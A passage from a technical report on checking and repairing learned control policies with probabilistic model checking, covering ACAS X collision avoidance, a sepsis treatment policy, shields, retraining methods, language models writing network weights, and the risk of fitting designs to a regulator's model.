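The model checker PRISM could not analyse even a simplified version, so the researchers wrote their own program. It works backwards from the end of the encounter and keeps the values for only one second of the encounter in memory at a time, which cuts memory use by 97.5%.

The first calculation put the probability of a near mid-air collision from the worst starting state at 0.000692, or about one in 1,400. Most of the likely paths involved a pilot who reacted late, so the calculation was repeated for encounters in which the pilot always responds at once. The highest probability fell to about one in 43 million.

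This comparison may exaggerate the effect of late responses. The second figure is a conditional probability, and the model's pilots respond at once to only one new advisory in five or six. Encounters with two advisories can therefore have as little as one-thirtieth the weight of encounters with none. But even if the second figure were 30 times higher, it would still be only about a thousandth of the first.

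The remaining likely paths showed what can go wrong even with a perfect pilot. In one, the pilot's aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs fast enough to pass well above it, so ACAS X issues no alert. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb too. Seven seconds later, ACAS X advises the pilot to descend, but the intruder's climb slows at the same moment and the aircraft end up 100 feet apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the most likely collision required such awkward timing.

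Their second property concerned silence when a collision is likely. A plot of the table had shown a region where the aircraft are at almost the same height, only seconds apart, and ACAS X gives no advisory. They wrote this as

P=?(◇(P=1(X COC) ∧ P>0.1(◇ NMAC)))

where X means "in the next step", COC is the "clear of conflict" message and NMAC is a near mid-air collision. The formula gives the probability of ever reaching a state in which the next message is certain to be "clear of conflict" although the chance of a near collision exceeds 10%. For two aircraft in level flight less than 100 feet apart in height, this probability was 1 from about 12 seconds before the end. From the starting states, however, it was never more than 0.3%. The plot alone would have made the problem look much bigger than it was.

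The third property was a split advisory, in which ACAS X issues an alert, cancels it and then issues another. In one likely path, it tells a descending pilot to climb, withdraws the advice after two seconds when the intruder levels off, and a second later tells the pilot to descend. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that the scoring may encourage this. The optimisation program penalises each new alert, penalises a direct reversal more heavily, and gives a small reward for returning to "clear of conflict". Cancelling the first alert and issuing another therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a reversal, although pilots might find it just as confusing. If this explanation is right, the fault is in how the designers scored these actions.

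### Comparing a table with the best alternative

For a single requirement, the best achievable result is one number, but a collision-avoidance system has to limit its alerts as well as avoid collisions. Constant alerts could prevent more collisions, but pilots would stop trusting the system. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou wrote an algorithm that takes a target for each quantity, such as fewer near collisions with no more alerts than before. In their tests, it always found a table that met the targets or proved that none existed for that grid.

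They first tried something simpler, which was to recompute the table on finer grids with the original costs. The new tables scored better on those costs but allowed significantly more near collisions than the original, because they saved on alerts. With the new algorithm, they found a table that was safer at almost the same alert rate. They evaluated both tables on two grids and in simulations that use no grid:

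| Evaluation | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters, original table | Improved table |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser grid | 4.85 | 4.19 |
| Finer grid | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| Simulation (95% range) | 2.48–2.58 | 2.06–2.16 |

The improved table is safer in every row, by 14% to 20%. But nearly half of the risk computed for the original table on the coarser grid does not appear in simulation, so that part was an error introduced by the grid. Small differences are even less reliable. The improved table gave slightly fewer alerts than the original on the coarser grid and slightly more on the finer one. A designer can use a coarse model to find large improvements, but should confirm small ones by simulation.

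Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, whose team included researchers from Johns Hopkins University, checked their model against simulation more directly in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016). For every state in a Markov chain of aircraft flight and ACAS X, they computed the probability of events such as near collisions and undesirable sequences of advisories, and the most likely sequence of states leading to each event. They then confirmed many observations in more detailed simulations of the full system, so these are less likely to be artefacts of the chain.

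### Proofs for 649 billion table entries

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, avoided the grid's effect on aircraft motion by treating the encounter as a hybrid system, in which aircraft move continuously and advisories change at separate moments. For each advisory, they derived a "safe region", a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision, and proved it safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera. Checking an entry in the ACAS X table then took only arithmetic.

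The analysis covered all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values in a newer version of the table, but left out one recently added advisory. Assuming pilots responded after three seconds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or "unresolvable", meaning that no available advisory would have been safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table gave an advisory outside its safe region although a safe one was available. The 97.7% combines safe points with unresolvable ones and gives every point equal weight, regardless of how often aircraft encounter it, so it is not a safety rate.

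The share of counterexamples was slightly higher, at 2.4%, when pilots responded immediately. A prompt pilot can probably escape from some positions that a slower one cannot, so a poor advisory there counts as a failure of the table.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. If neither changed course, they would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed. ACAS X tells the pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 67 feet. Jeannin and colleagues traced the near miss to the table's inaccurate estimate of how soon the aircraft would meet horizontally.

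Many of the other counterexamples are false alarms because the proofs assume that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. The proofs also assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, so a point that passes may still be dangerous if the intruder turns. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) addresses this restriction, which it argues had limited the value of earlier guarantees in real encounters.

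The hybrid proofs and the probabilistic analyses have complementary weaknesses. Fifteen billion counterexamples are too many to investigate, and the proofs don't show which are likely. A probabilistic model could rank them by how often aircraft reach each one.

### What reached the designers and the regulators

Jeannin and colleagues worked with the ACAS X development team, with FAA funding, and their findings changed the system. They passed their counterexamples to the team, and reported in 2015 that it was improving the timing estimates because of the "do not climb" case. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also chose their tasks with the team and expected their results to contribute to certification. But access restrictions limited them to an older version, and they reported recommendations rather than design changes.

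The approvals came later and relied on other evidence. RTCA, which writes US standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, entered international standards through ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022). ICAO based the change on "extensive evaluations" with the same safety simulation it had used for the current version of TCAS. The simulation indicated that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% and cause fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

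European validation was similar. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership for air traffic research, describes running the new logic on encounters from several statistical models, including one for geometries like that of the Überlingen collision. The European Commission (2025) then adopted ICAO's amendment, and airliners in Europe have been able to use ACAS Xa since 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal.

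Each manufacturer also needs approval for its own equipment. Maggard (2023) states in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, that an incorrect or missing advisory counts as a hazardous failure, so the software has to meet assurance level B. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020, but by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for approval under it.

ACAS X is therefore good evidence that designers can use formal analysis to find faults. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator will accept a computed probability, because the published case for approval relied on simulations comparing ACAS X with the system already in service.

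### A perfect score for the wrong reasons

In the ACAS X analyses, designers started from failures, but the sepsis policy that Gross checked had none to start from, because its survival probability of 0.8751 is the highest that any policy can achieve in the model. The lowest achievable probability is 0.633, so the random policy's 0.78 is about 60% of the way from the worst result to the best.

Gross then investigated which measurements the network used. One method, feature pruning, disconnects a single input by setting its outgoing weights to zero. COOL-MC rebuilds the chain for the altered network and recomputes the survival probability. The size of the drop shows how much the policy depended on that input. Disconnecting the input for the amount of intravenous fluid given in the previous four hours caused by far the largest drop.

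A second method, which doesn't change the weights, shuffles one input's values among patients and measures how much the network's choices change. The previous fluid dose ranked as the most important input in 93.4% of states, and every patient passes through at least one of those states. Gross concludes that the policy may mostly continue or adjust the last dose, without responding much to how the patient's organs are doing.

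The survival probability could not reveal this, because it depends only on which treatment the network chooses in each state. COOL-MC queries the network with the average measurements of each patient group, and in those averages the previous dose and the patient's condition are correlated. A network could identify a group by its average dose and output the right treatment for it. The training made this easier, because Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy, then continued with a shield, which replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one.

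The weakness would matter for patients whose recorded dose is unusual for their condition. For example, a patient might arrive from another hospital with no record of earlier fluids. The network would receive a dose of zero alongside the measurements of someone who had already received several litres, and the model contains no such patient.

The evidence is limited, too, because the previous dose is medically relevant and a good policy should use it. Disconnecting an input also puts the network in a situation that didn't occur in training, and a large drop in survival doesn't prove that the network doesn't use anything else. A more direct test would vary the previous dose within a realistic range, keep the other measurements fixed, and check whether the treatment still makes sense.

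Gross repeats the ICU-Sepsis developers' warning that the model should not guide medical practice. He adds that grouping patients loses clinical detail and that standards of care may have changed since the hospital made its records.

### Hazards that no policy can avoid

Gross also used the full MDP to find out which bad events treatment can influence. These are the lowest probabilities that any policy can achieve:

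| Event | Lowest achievable probability |
|---|---|
| Severe organ failure (a score in the worst quarter of states) | 0.443 |
| Low blood pressure (the lowest quarter) | 0.527 |
| Both at the same time | 0.187 |
| Death without ever having severe organ failure | 0.050 |

No policy could meet a requirement that at most 30% of patients develop severe organ failure. The probability of severe organ failure combined with high lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, ranges from 0.205 to 0.415 depending on the policy, so treatment can make a large difference.

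These minimums include patients who already have the condition when they arrive at intensive care, so 0.443 doesn't measure how often sepsis gets worse in hospital. Each minimum may also require a different policy, so a designer can't assume that one network could achieve them all. For example, the policy that best avoids low blood pressure may not save the most lives.

### When the policy is not to blame

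A high failure probability in some state can have four causes: a coarse abstraction, a wrong environment model, an unavoidable hazard or a bad policy. Only the last calls for a new policy. A designer can separate them in this order:

1. Simulate the real network from exact points inside the failing cell. If it fails much less often than the bound allows, split the cell and recompute.
2. Compute the best result any policy could achieve from the same state. If the policy is already close to it, retraining will not help within this model.
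3. Extract the likely failure paths and list the model's probabilities that they depend on. Vary those probabilities within the range the evidence allows, and replay the paths in a more detailed simulator. If the failures disappear, correct the model and return to step 2.
4. Find the decisions with the largest losses, weighted by how often the system reaches them. If the network copies a table, check whether the table makes the same choices.

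The first step takes little effort, and skipping it can waste the work done on the others if most of the bound comes from large cells, as it did in the first VerticalCAS runs.

The second step depends on which actions the model includes. The ACAS X analyses considered only vertical advisories, so a collision that looks unavoidable might be avoided if the pilot could turn. ICU-Sepsis leaves out rarely used treatments, one of which might help patients who cannot be saved with the treatments in the model. A hazard that is unavoidable in the model may therefore be a reason to give the system more options.

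Repeated events need particular attention in the third step because errors in their assumed probability compound. For example, halving the assumed 20% chance per second that a VerticalCAS pilot accelerates the wrong way makes a path where this happens five seconds in a row 32 times less likely. A designer who retrained the network to handle such a path might make the network worse at common encounters because of a doubtful assumption.

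The fourth step can lead back to the program that generated the policy. Early in their work on VerticalCAS, Katz and colleagues found a bounds error in how they had generated the policy through model checking. A bounds error is a mistake about the limits of a range, such as a calculation that stops at the wrong altitude. They say that model checking detected their error easily and that it might otherwise have been easy to overlook. A map of failure probabilities can reveal such an error even if the network matches its table, because the map may show high risk where the aircraft should easily avoid each other.

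In the finished VerticalCAS analysis, the steep-descent cell with the highest bound has the pilot's own aircraft descending at between 99.2 and 100 feet per second, and the model's range ends at 100. The high bound may reflect a real risk, because a fast descent takes time to stop, but it could also come from how the program handles an aircraft that accelerates past the limit. Before changing the network, a designer should check this, for example by extending the range to 120 feet per second and seeing whether the peak stays where it is or moves to the new edge.

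## Changing the policy in response to verification results

If the diagnosis shows that the policy itself is at fault, a designer can retrain the network, edit its weights directly, or leave it alone and add a shield, a component that replaces an action when that action would break a safety rule. These options change different amounts of the policy, which affects how much the designer has to check again:

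| Change | What the designer needs | What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A success probability for each region of starting states | Potentially every decision | Every requirement, from every region |
| Editing the weights | The model, the requirement and usually a list of faulty decisions | Anything from one decision to all of them | Every requirement, unless the edit is provably local |
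| Adding a shield | A model and a limit on risk | The actions that the shield blocks, and whatever follows from them | The network and shield together, including whether the system still does its job |

### Retraining where the policy is weak

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an average, so a network can score well overall and still fail from a few starting points. It also usually maximises a substitute for the requirement, like the points on Racetrack. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise would match the requirement, but a network would learn very little from it on a large map, because an untrained driver hardly ever gets there.

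Evaluation stages bring the actual requirement into training. Timo Gros and others first published the method in 2021, and Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) extended it in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*. On Racetrack it works like this:

1. Train the network as usual for 10,000 runs.
2. Pause, and use statistical model checking to estimate the probability of success from one state in each region. A region is a single map cell, and the car starts at rest.
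3. Train for another 10,000 runs, with more weight on the regions that did badly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten stages.

One version of step 3 starts more runs in the weak regions. The chance of starting in region i is proportional to

βᵢ × (1 − Eᵢ + 0.2)

where βᵢ is the region's usual share of starts and Eᵢ is its estimated success probability. If two regions have equal shares and success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their weights are 0.3 and 0.8, so 73% of the new runs start in the weaker one. The constant 0.2, which the 2021 version lacked, keeps some practice going everywhere. Without it, a region with a perfect score would get no more runs, and the network might forget how to drive there.

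Deep Q-learning stores past moves in a memory and trains the network on moves drawn from it at random. The other version draws more often on moves from runs that began in weak regions.

Gros and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary deep Q-learning on Barto-big and on two new maps with dead ends, Maze and River. The variance of the reward across starting cells fell by up to about 40%, most clearly on Maze. When they scored the regions by the probability of reaching the goal, that probability rose on Maze and River but not on Barto-big, which has a simpler layout. The increase was mostly in the dead ends, where a car first has to drive away from the goal.

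The method helped much less with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are. After ordinary training, the policy could drive only near the goal line. Adding evaluation stages enlarged the area it could handle, but it still could not handle most of the map. The published figures are the best from several training attempts, so a designer who trains once may get worse results.

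Every method in the comparison had 110,000 training runs, but evaluation needs additional runs. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the simple formula gives 738 runs per cell. Barto-big has 990 cells, including walls, so evaluating one stage could take up to 730,000 runs, compared with 10,000 training runs between stages. Better statistical methods need fewer runs, and an evaluation run takes less computation than a training run because the weights stay fixed. Even so, giving ordinary training the same total computing time would be fairer and might narrow the gap.

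After retraining, the designer has to check every region again, including those where the policy did well before, because all the network's decisions depend on the same weights. For example, extra training in a dead end can change how the car drives near the goal. The final check also needs fresh runs and a smaller error. Gros and colleagues used an error of 0.01 for goal probabilities, which takes about 25 times as many runs per cell as an error of 0.05.

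### Restarting from saved states

Evaluation stages need many possible starting points, because a system that always starts in the same situation has only one region to choose from. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement with the RARE method, which they had described in an earlier version of the paper in 2024.

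During training, RARE saves states that the network has rarely visited or whose value it predicted badly. It keeps a limited selection of these states, between 127 and 292 on the Racetrack maps, and starts later runs from them. This requires either a simulator that can jump to a saved state or a second policy that can reach it.

RARE also measures weakness differently, ranking states by regret, which is the best achievable success probability minus the policy's current one. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability 0.4 from one state and 0.6 from another, and the best achievable values are 0.45 and 0.9. Evaluation stages would concentrate on the first state, although its regret is only 0.05, while RARE would concentrate on the second, whose regret is 0.3.

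The best achievable value is unknown, so the program uses the highest value it has measured near that state, or 1 if it has measured none. If every network so far has made the same mistake, the estimated regret is close to zero and training moves elsewhere. When the model is small enough to enumerate, a model checker could compute the exact value.

On one Racetrack map where the car always starts in the same corner, ordinary deep Q-learning produced a network that reached the goal with probability 0.50. The probability was 0.65 with Go-Explore, an existing method that returns to rarely visited states without considering safety, and 0.74 with RARE. On a grid with moving obstacles and a door, ordinary training never found the goal, and RARE did better than Go-Explore. RARE had no clear advantage on the River map. The averages exclude training runs that never reached the goal, so they don't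 show how often training fails completely.

Gros and colleagues also tested whether regret itself was useful, on a map they designed with an alley from which even a perfect driver often crashes. Without regret, the program spent too much of its training there. Using regret reduced that practice and raised the program's overall probability of reaching the goal.

Scherer's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, adapted RARE to simulated robots with continuous positions and controls. The adapted algorithm often raised the average survival probability or made results less variable in a circle-driving task, but the gains depended on the robot, the task and the reward. These results are weak evidence that the method would help with aircraft control or drug dosing.

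### Letting a language model write the weights

Retraining adjusts weights in many small steps. A language model can instead write them outright, as numbers in its answer. This is easier than it sounds because small networks can express simple rules exactly. Many networks consist of units that output relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole-number input f, such as a taxi's fuel level,

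relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c, and 0 if it is lower. With c = 4, a fuel level of 7 gives 4 − 3 = 1, and a level of 3 gives 0 − 0 = 0. A further unit, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1), is 1 only if two such tests both succeed. The language model can therefore decide on a rule in words and translate it into weights.

Gross tested this in the November 2026 study of weight-space programming. A language model receives the environment model, the PCTL property, a short description of the task and the shape of the network. It writes all the weights and lists some states with the intended action for each, so that a program can catch simple mistakes. In an optional second step, it is given up to 200 states where the network's action is not optimal and edits the weights. Storm then computes the probability for the PCTL property. If the network fails, the language model receives that probability,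 a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run. This feedback does not identify which decisions caused the failure, so the language model has to infer them.

The main experiment had three tasks:

| Task | Inputs | States | Best achievable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 1 | 17 | 0.822 |
| Transporter: complete two taxi jobs without running out of fuel | 10 | 8,560 | 1 |
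| Stock Market: turn a capital of 5 into 50 | 5 | 14,551 | 1 |

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each attempted every task three times. All 18 networks reached the best achievable probability as first written, before either model had seen an optimal action or a result from Storm. This is good evidence that language models can write small policies, but it doesn't test the feedback, because none of the networks needed correcting.

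### A repair that raised accuracy and broke the requirement

Gross then added a safety requirement to the taxi task. The taxi must complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2)

All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement. In one run, the initial network already met it, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The second step raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. After one round of feedback from Storm, the language model edited the weights again and the probability returned to 1.

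Accuracy is a poor proxy because it counts all states equally, however often the system visits them. At 98.4% accuracy, up to about 110 of the model's 6,880 states still had a wrong action. The individual taxi networks in the study met each requirement with probability 1 or 0, so a single wrong decision on the taxi's usual route could make it fail every time. Accuracy can also greatly understate how well a policy performs. Two of the taxi networks in the main experiment chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and were still certain to complete both jobs, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome.

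An applicant who retrains a network that copies a table of collision-avoidance scores has to compute the collision probability again, even if the new version matches the table more closely.

The taxi run shows that Storm's feedback can help fix a network, but this happened in only one of 24 runs, and an earlier repair had caused the fault. The networks were also tiny. A taxi network has about 1,600 weights, compared with roughly 800,000 in the sepsis network. Even at this size, 40 of the 95 answers had the wrong shape, usually because the language model miscounted the rows of a matrix. Gross also notes that the language models may have seen these tasks, or similar policies, in training.

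In all these tasks, Storm can compute an optimal action for every state, so a designer could use that table of actions instead of a network. Editing weights would be more valuable where no such table exists, but then the optional repair step has no list of optimal actions to work from. Gross suggests using the third step alone to repair policies that came from reinforcement learning, but the study doesn't test this.

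### Patches that leave the rest alone

Changing one weight in a neural policy can affect its decisions all over the state space. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using controllers that divide the inputs into cells and have one action per cell. Such a controller is exactly equivalent to a logic circuit, so a program can change the action in one cell without changing the others.

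Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, follows boxes of possible states forward from the start. When a box leads to an unsafe state, it searches for a safer action in the cell that contains the box. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again, because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. It then resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the patch affects. They used it to repair unsafe controllers in three simulated control tasks. ReachECO checks for absolute safety and doesn't compute probabilities, so it can't repair a policy whose requirement allows some failures.

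Local patches are also much easier to recheck. As with a network converted for an onboard computer, the probability of meeting any requirement, even one the designer wasn't thinking about, can change by at most the probability that the old system ever reaches a state where the new policy chooses a different action. This bound is useless after ordinary retraining, which may change the action in states that every run visits.

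### Adding a shield

A shield leaves the network's weights alone. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that computes one from an environment model. For each state s and action a, it calculates

risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × Pmin(s′)

where Pmin(s′) is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most some limit δ. It can give the network a list of allowed actions to choose from, or wait for the network's choice and replace it if necessary. If no action is within the limit, it falls back on the least risky.

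In the four-state sepsis example, suppose again that the middle state offers a second treatment, a1, with a survival probability of 0.5. The risks of death are:

| State | Risk of a0 | Risk of a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With δ = 0.25, the shield blocks a1 in both states. A policy that chooses a0 at the start and a1 in the middle state has a survival probability of 0.65 without the shield and 0.86 with it. If δ were 0.6, the shield would allow a1 in the middle state, and the survival probability would stay at 0.65.

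The tool can use a simplified model that contains only what matters for safety, so a shield may be feasible even when checking the full system is not. But the designer then has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the simplified model. An error in that function would make the shield look up the wrong risk, so the function needs checking too.

### Why the network and shield need a joint check

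The limit δ applies to one decision at a time. The risk calculation assumes the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but the network may take another permitted risk at the next step. Suppose a drone can choose between a safe route and a shortcut with a 4% chance of a crash, and δ is 0.05. The shortcut is always allowed, because the drone could take the safe route on every later trip. If the network chooses the shortcut on 50 trips, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a similar example where a rule for single decisions permits a policy whose overall failure probability is arbitrarily close to 1.

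*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that better rules can't entirely solve this problem, because no shield can both keep every policy within the overall limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe action and an action that always fails, and the overall limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the failing action in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the robot is in the left room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one, so it either blocks an acceptable policy or permits an unacceptable one.

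Heck and colleagues also construct shields that do guarantee the overall limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it can't observe, and in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a traditional zero-risk shield would allow. A more flexible kind uses recorded histories and allows more actions as the record grows, but that record can need to be very large.

A designer with one finished network can check the network and shield together as a single policy, as with a monitor and a backup controller, and doesn't need a guarantee for every possible policy. The check needs extra states if the shield's decisions depend on what happened earlier.

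The joint check should also cover whether the system completes its task. For example, if a car has to pass through a gap with a crash risk of 0.06 and δ is 0.05, the shield replaces every attempt with braking, which prevents a crash but also keeps the car from reaching its destination.

### Does the repair ever finish?

If the policy is a table of actions and there is a single requirement, repair always ends at the best achievable policy. The designer computes the success probability from every state and changes an action only if another would lead to a higher probability under the current policy. Each change raises the success probability in that state and never lowers it in any other. Since there are only finitely many tables, the process must end.

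This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks because a designer usually can't change the action in one state without affecting others. Kresse and colleagues note that repair by further training has no guarantee of termination or progress. Evaluation stages and Gross's procedure both stop after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the policy is good enough. Gross's procedure then returns the best network that Storm has checked. ReachECO provably terminates, but it may end without a repair. If it tries every action, it is certain to find a repair when one exists within its abstraction.

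Even a process that converges may be too slow. The full VerticalCAS bound took about ten days to compute, so ten rounds of retraining and checking would take more than three months. Designers could use rough checks during development and save the full one for the final candidate. In evaluation stages, a rough check would have a larger sampling error. With cells, it could use a coarser division, but only if the bounds were still tight enough to be informative. The first VerticalCAS bounds were 1.0, so a designer could have improved the network considerably without seeing any change in them.

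Reusing earlier results can also help. The VerticalCAS calculation works backwards from when the aircraft meet, so if a patch changes only advisories with at least 30 seconds left, all the bounds for moments with less than 30 seconds left remain valid. Retraining the networks would probably change some advisories at every stage, leaving little to reuse.

Certificates make small edits quicker to test, because the designer only has to repeat the certificate's check in the states where the action changed. The earlier certificate for the sepsis example gave 0.2 at the start and 0.25 in the middle state. If an edit changes the action at the start from a0 to a1, the certificate's average value one step later becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. This exceeds 0.2, so the old certificate fails. Had the average been at most 0.2, this single calculation would have shown that the old bound still applies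 to the whole system. A failed test doesn't prove that the edit is harmful, because a different certificate might work.

### Fixing one requirement can break another

The taxi repair corrected decisions but broke a requirement. Gross's other tests also show that meeting one requirement can be little evidence of meeting another. All six taxi networks from the main experiment completed two jobs with probability 1, but two of them failed the fuel requirement every time. When Gross extended the task to three jobs, two of the six never completed the third. The earlier check could not have found this because it stopped at the end of the second job.

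Shared weights cause some of these regressions. Others would occur even if the policy were stored as a table, because one action may have to satisfy several requirements. In ReachECO, separate repairs can require different actions in the same cell, so the program has to find a set of patches that works for all the repairs at once. Changing an early action can also send the system into states it used to avoid, where nobody has had a reason to correct the policy's mistakes.

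A designer should therefore recheck every requirement after each change, which often takes less time than it sounds. On the 10 × 10 grid, building the chain took 13 times as long as solving it. A chain that includes all the states relevant to any of the requirements can be used to check them all, so each additional requirement might add only minutes. With simulation, the program can test several requirements on the same runs.

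Rechecking finds regressions but doesn't prevent a designer from returning to an earlier failure. Suppose the limits are 0.01 for near collisions and 0.05 for needless alerts. The first network scores 0.02 and 0.03, so it exceeds the limit for near collisions. The designer retrains it to be more cautious, and it scores 0.008 and 0.07, which exceeds the limit for needless alerts. Retraining to reduce alerts may then produce a network much like the first.

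Before changing the policy again, it is worth computing whether any policy can meet both limits, as von Essen and Giannakopoulou's algorithm did for ACAS X. If such a policy exists, the designer can train the network to copy it and then check the copy. If not, the applicant has to give the system more options or ask the authority to relax a limit.

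## Using the same model for design and for approval

Designers who repair a policy use a model to check whether the new version is better. If the authority then judges the final version on the same model, a good result could mean either that the policy is safe or that the designer has fitted it to the model. This problem arises with the second use Gros and colleagues propose for the model, feedback to designers, but not in the scenario they began with, where the network comes from a different party and may have been developed without the model.

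MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, can use the same model to train a network and to check it. Gros and colleagues call it the most important work based on their method. The user supplies an MDP and a requirement to reach a goal while avoiding bad states. MoGym turns the MDP into a training environment, then uses statistical model checking to estimate the trained network's probability of success on the same MDP. It can also check a network trained elsewhere, so training and checking don't have to share a model.

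MoGym's developers checked networks after every 1,000 practice runs on Racetrack and on a small model of city driving. Late in Racetrack training, the average score was fairly steady, but the probability of reaching the goal swung between about 20% and nearly the best achievable. The best Racetrack network reached the goal with an estimated probability of 97.30%, compared with 99.99% for an optimal policy. In the city model, the best network's estimate was 86.57%, above the theoretical maximum of 86.45%. The excess is within the margin of error of one percentage point, and picking the highest of many estimates makes such a result more likely.

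### Lucky runs

Suppose ten designs each fail with probability 0.05 in the model, and the designer simulates each one 1,000 times. The design with the fewest failures will typically have an estimated failure probability of about 0.04, by chance, but new runs of it would average 0.05. The designer can avoid this bias by choosing a design first and then testing it with new random numbers. In the PyDSMC experiments, Gros and colleagues kept their evaluation runs separate from training, which removes one source of error. A designer who then picks the highest point on the evaluation curve still needs new runs to estimate how well the network at that point performs.

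The alternative is to simulate every candidate often enough for all the estimates to be accurate at once. For 100 candidates fixed in advance, each estimate can have only a 0.05% chance of falling outside the margin of error, instead of 5%. With a margin of 0.01, the sample-size formula then gives 41,471 runs per candidate instead of 18,445, or about 4.1 million in total. Retesting only the winner takes 18,445 runs. Enumeration avoids the problem because it involves no random runs.

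### Flattering errors

Neither more runs nor exact computation helps if the model itself is wrong. Suppose ten designs each fail with probability 0.05 in the real world. The model misjudges each by a different amount because each design relies on different parts of the model. If these errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero. The model's estimate for the best-looking design will therefore average 0.05 − 0.0154, or about 0.035.

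| What the designer chooses from | Average failure probability in the model | Average true failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Ten equally good designs | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| A hundred equally good designs | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Ten designs whose true values also vary, with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.039 |

With an acceptance threshold of 0.04, a design from the first row has a 16% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one of ten such designs passes is 82%.

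The last row is probably the most realistic. Choosing with a flawed model still gives the designer a better policy, with a true failure probability of 0.039 instead of 0.050. But the authority sees an estimate of 0.028, more than a quarter below the true value.

The selection effect comes only from the part of the error that differs between designs. If real pilots respond more slowly than modelled ones, every policy may look too safe by the same amount, but picking the best of them doesn't widen the gap between modelled and actual safety.

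Training a policy on a model involves this kind of choice in every state. Suppose the middle state of the sepsis example has ten treatments, each with a true survival chance of 0.8, and the modeller estimated each chance from 20 patients. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.93 on average. An optimisation program will choose that treatment, and an exact model check will then give an overall survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.93 = 0.95, although the true probability is still 0.86.

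The sepsis policy that Gross checked is the best possible in a model built from such counts. An optimiser looks for high scores, and some of the highest come from errors in the model, even when nobody intends to exploit them. The policy's survival probability of 0.8751 is therefore probably too high, though nobody knows by how much. The warehouse robot that Delgrange describes could likewise prefer its rarely used shortcut, which may look safe only because the model has never included the forklifts there.

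### Sharing the model or withholding it

Designers benefit from having the authority's model because they can find faults before an expensive application, as Katz and colleagues found the error in their own policy generator. They also know what counts as good enough for approval. If the model is public, outside experts can point out its mistakes.

Bank regulators have argued for years about whether to disclose the models they use in stress tests. The US Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much banks would lose in a severe recession. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show that revealing the models leads banks to game the test, while secrecy can make them avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. A developer of sepsis policies might similarly leave out a helpful treatment because the authority's model might undervalue it. A regulator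 can counter this caution by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for example when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued for secrecy in a 2016 speech quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Tarullo warned that with full disclosure, firms could "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Guynn, in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, replies that much of what people call gaming is "indistinguishable from compliance", like driving at 74.9 when the speed limit is 75. Guynn is more persuaded by the narrower worry that banks could improve their results without reducing their risks, but doesn't think it justifies secrecy.

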